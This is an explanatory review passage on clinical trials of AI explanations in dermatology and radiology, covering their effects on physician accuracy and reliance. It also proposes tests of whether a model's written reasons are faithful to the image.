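Three radiologists prepared all the explanations by hand to imitate a good AI system. No model had made the predictions, so the explanations could not be faithful to one. They were only plausible marks on the image, but they still changed how physicians worked.

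### Melanoma explanations from a real model

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a working model that resembles a concept bottleneck. The model looks for named signs, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and predicts melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation lists the signs it found and outlines each one on the image. Clinicians diagnosed skin images first on their own, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation.

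| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone clearly improved accuracy, but adding the explanation produced no significant further gain (p = 0.34). The explanation also did not help clinicians reject wrong advice. Their agreement with wrong predictions rose by 4.8 points (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the true effect could be a slight improvement or a substantial worsening.

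Clinicians' confidence rose by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the same lesions a second time. The clinicians trusted the model about equally when it was confident and when it was uncertain, with average trust ratings of 6.95 and 6.96. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy gained more from explanations than from the diagnosis alone. Clinicians who rarely performed dermoscopy had the largest drop in accuracy when the explanations appeared.

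The next study had a more favourable result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, improved the model and showed only its most confident explanation instead of every sign it had predicted. When 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images, their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists and fell for 20.

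Each set contained eight melanomas and eight harmless moles, so one extra correct answer raised a dermatologist's score by 6.25 points. The average gain was therefore less than half an image per person. The dermatologists always saw the explanations when they read the same images a second time, and seeing the images again could also have helped. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely because studies suggest that physicians remember previously seen scans poorly, but those studies were about radiology.

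The dermatologists may have improved by agreeing with the model more often rather than by catching its errors. In the eye-tracking analysis, which covered 753 diagnoses in each phase, disagreements with the model fell from 109 to 95. The model's balanced accuracy on internal test images was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists', so agreeing with it more often could raise their scores even if they missed just as many of its mistakes. When the model was wrong, the number of times their gaze paused did not differ significantly between the two phases.

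*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding a gradient heat map to the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. The review judged only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, to be at low risk of bias.

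### Marks on brain scans

Image explanations helped most in a task where physicians often rejected good advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head CT cases. Everyone read every case in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The order was random, which avoids the main weakness of the melanoma studies.

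The marks reduced underreliance on the AI and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The study included 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, and the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28) compared with no AI. With such advice, a reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time.

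This comparison measures the combined effect of the prediction and the marks, and it excludes wrong predictions. It shows that marked predictions can be useful, but not that the marks help a reader notice when a prediction is wrong.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. That comparison depends partly on the mix of good and bad advice. In 50 cases with advice that is right 80% of the time, physicians have 40 chances to reject good advice and only 10 to accept bad advice. Rejecting 10% of the good advice causes four errors, as many as accepting 40% of the bad advice. With a less accurate model, overreliance could become the larger problem.

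A visible bleed also suits this kind of explanation because a reader can check the marked place for blood, whether or not the model used the blood to make its prediction. But checking takes time, and Yesil reports that even correct advice with marks did not significantly shorten reading time.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Some newer models accept both images and text and can write out reasons for a diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats with 101 US radiologists. The team, mainly from LMU Munich, assigned 24 of them to work without the model and divided the others among the formats:

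- A diagnosis with no reasons or a short statement that mostly repeated the case description.
- A list of the five likeliest diagnoses, each with a short justification.
- One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

Each radiologist wrote diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had one or two CT or MRI images and a description averaging 55 words. GPT-4 produced the advice from the images and description, and the researchers left its errors in place. They counted only fully correct diagnoses as correct and found similar results when they also accepted partly correct ones.

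| | Diagnosis | List | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's first answer right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain over no model, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed right advice | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

Each range in the table gives one figure for diagnoses with correct explanations and one for diagnoses with incorrect explanations. For lists, "followed" means the radiologist chose the first diagnosis.

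Step-by-step reasons did best overall, 7.2 points above the diagnosis format (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points above lists (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being able to inspect the reasoning, which helps them override errors. Radiologists followed a wrong first entry on a list more than twice as often as they followed a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, which supports that explanation.

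Radiologists accepted wrong advice about equally often with step-by-step reasons as with the diagnosis format, so most of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasons came from cases in which the model was right. With step-by-step reasons, the model was right in 80% of cases and radiologists followed at least 90.8% of that advice, which gives correct diagnoses in at least 72.6% of cases. With the diagnosis format, the figure is at most 75% × 90.1%, or 67.6%. Correct advice therefore accounts for at least 5 of the 7.2 points. Asking for steps improved the model's answers, and radiologists were at least as willing to follow its correct advice.

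Step-by-step reasons still outperformed both other formats after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the advantage disappeared in cases where all three formats were entirely right or entirely wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with the diagnosis format. The researchers point out that limiting the analysis to these cases leaves out the ones where the format made the most difference. Adjusting for reading time and the length of the advice and answers reduced the gain over no model from 12.2 points to 4.6.

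The evidence on errors is also limited. The step-by-step model gave only four wrong diagnoses, each seen by 23 radiologists, and these were not on exactly the same cases as the other formats' errors. A different set of four could easily produce a different rate.

Lists can mislead physicians even though physicians are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop searching for others. That would not explain every mistake, because in three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list.

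### Better writing can make errors more persuasive

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on another chest imaging study, published in *Radiology* on 11 August 2026. Higher-quality written explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. Expertise and confidence both helped readers resist wrong suggestions, and expertise helped more.

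The timing of an explanation may also matter. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, in which clinicians performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Explanations increased reliance on the model when people saw them before forming their own assessment. According to HospiMedica, the suggested remedy is to make users commit to an initial diagnosis before they see the AI's output.

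Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly helped. Both findings could be true if early advice carries more weight, because it would then help when the model is right and do more harm when it is wrong. Recording an initial diagnosis also lets the hospital count how often the model changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one and how often it did the reverse.

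### How to test a written reason

A sentence such as "The heart is enlarged" can be true of an X-ray without having influenced the model's answer. The model may have learned that physicians usually write this sentence after a diagnosis of heart failure. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found models' explanations unfaithful, and that such explanations do little to help verify how a model reached its answer.

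The example case in their paper shows how hard it is to judge from the text alone. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years. The written description said that MRI showed a mass behind the eye and that other scans showed masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and changes in the spine. GPT-4 listed these same findings in its step-by-step reasons, then concluded that she had an eye melanoma that had spread. Every imaging finding it cited was already in the written description.

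The simplest test is to remove the image and ask the model the same question again. If the answer stays the same, the image was not needed for it. Some answers will match by chance, so the test needs a baseline. If a model answers "yes" to 70% of yes-or-no questions and "no" to the rest, two unrelated sets of its answers will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

LLaVA-RAD, the radiology model that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested, almost always gave the same answer without the image. If it explained an answer by citing an opacity in the left lung, the explanation could be medically correct, but the model would probably have given the same answer without the image.

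Replacing the image with another patient's is often a better test than removing it, because a missing or blank image is unlike most of the model's training data. The text stays the same but the new scan shows a different condition, so a faithful explanation should no longer include findings that are absent from the new scan. The reverse test keeps the scan and changes the text. In the eye case, a researcher could delete the sentences about the mass and the liver and check whether the model still detects those findings in the images.

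The AuntMinnie article gives indirect evidence that text can matter more than the scan. The model in the *Radiology* study was 27% accurate before experts supplied written descriptions and 76% accurate afterwards. Reasoning from findings an expert has already described is evidently much easier than extracting them from the image. These figures measure accuracy, not whether the model's reasons were faithful.

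A more precise test changes only the finding given as the reason for a prediction. If the model diagnoses heart failure and the reason given is an enlarged heart, researchers can use software to redraw the heart at a normal size and leave the rest of the X-ray alone. They then check whether the diagnosis and the reason change.

| Answer changes? | Reason changes? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
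| Yes | Yes | The finding affected the answer, and the reason reported it |
| Yes | No | The edit affected the answer, but the written reason did not follow the scan |
| No | Yes | The model detected the finding but did not need it for this answer |
| No | No | The model probably wrote the reason without using the finding |

A reason can be true even if the answer doesn't change. For example, fluid in the lungs may be enough for the same diagnosis even if the heart is normal. The researcher should therefore also record the model's probability, which can fall without changing the answer, as it did when the visible sign was reversed in the 2,500-pixel example. A written reason that mentioned only that sign would be partly faithful but would omit most of the evidence.

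As with counterfactual images, the software may change more than the finding. Repeating the test with a similar-sized edit to an irrelevant part of the image would help detect this.

A faithful explanation must pass these tests, but a few successful edits do not guarantee that it is complete. A model's prediction could depend on both an enlarged heart and a hospital marker, while its explanation correctly includes the heart but omits the marker. Researchers have to test for suspected shortcuts separately.

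### When a checkable reason is enough

A written reason, like a finding from a concept bottleneck model, can help a physician care for a patient even if nobody knows how the model arrived at it. If the model reports a wrist fracture and the physician looks again and sees a clear one, the physician bases the decision to treat on the fracture itself.

Even a correct finding may be too weak to justify the decision. Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of patients with heart failure have a particular haze on their X-rays, and the two diseases are equally common. Confirming the haze raises the probability of pneumonia only from 50% to 57%. A model could list several correct but weak findings for the wrong diagnosis and leave out the one that contradicts it, so the physician also has to look for evidence against the diagnosis.

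A negative prediction is harder to check because there is no marked place to examine. If the model reports that a scan shows no cancer, the physician must read the whole scan. The model's reasons also can't replace a faithful explanation if the physician can't see the cited finding, or if the hospital wants to know whether the model will work on a new scanner. In those cases, deciding whether to trust the model requires knowing how it makes its predictions or having a track record under the same conditions.

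Stefan Feuerriegel, who co-authored the radiology trial, says in LMU München's press release *Medizinische Diagnosen* that a good AI answer must be checkable as well as correct. That is sound advice for an individual case, as long as the physician checks the reason against the scan rather than just judging whether it sounds sensible.

### Preferences and the missing choice

The explanations people want may also differ from those that help them catch errors. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that describe causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. This fits the questionnaire by Ketabi and colleagues, in which radiologists liked counterfactual explanations least.

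However, how satisfied physicians are with an explanation is a poor guide to how much they rely on the advice. In the first melanoma study, trust rose while accuracy barely changed. In the experiment with 220 physicians, explaining the advice with boxes led to different diagnoses than explaining it with typical X-rays, but the physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly.

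These trials compared explanations, or compared using a model with using none. None had physicians choose between a more accurate model and one that is more robust and easier to interpret, a choice that Mouton and colleagues left open.

A useful trial would let physicians work with both the more accurate model and the robust one, first on scans like those used in training and then on scans from another machine. It would record which model they chose before and after the change, and how often they followed each model when it was right and when it was wrong. If physicians saw only scans like those used in training, they would probably prefer the more accurate model, because the trial would not show them the benefit of the robust one.
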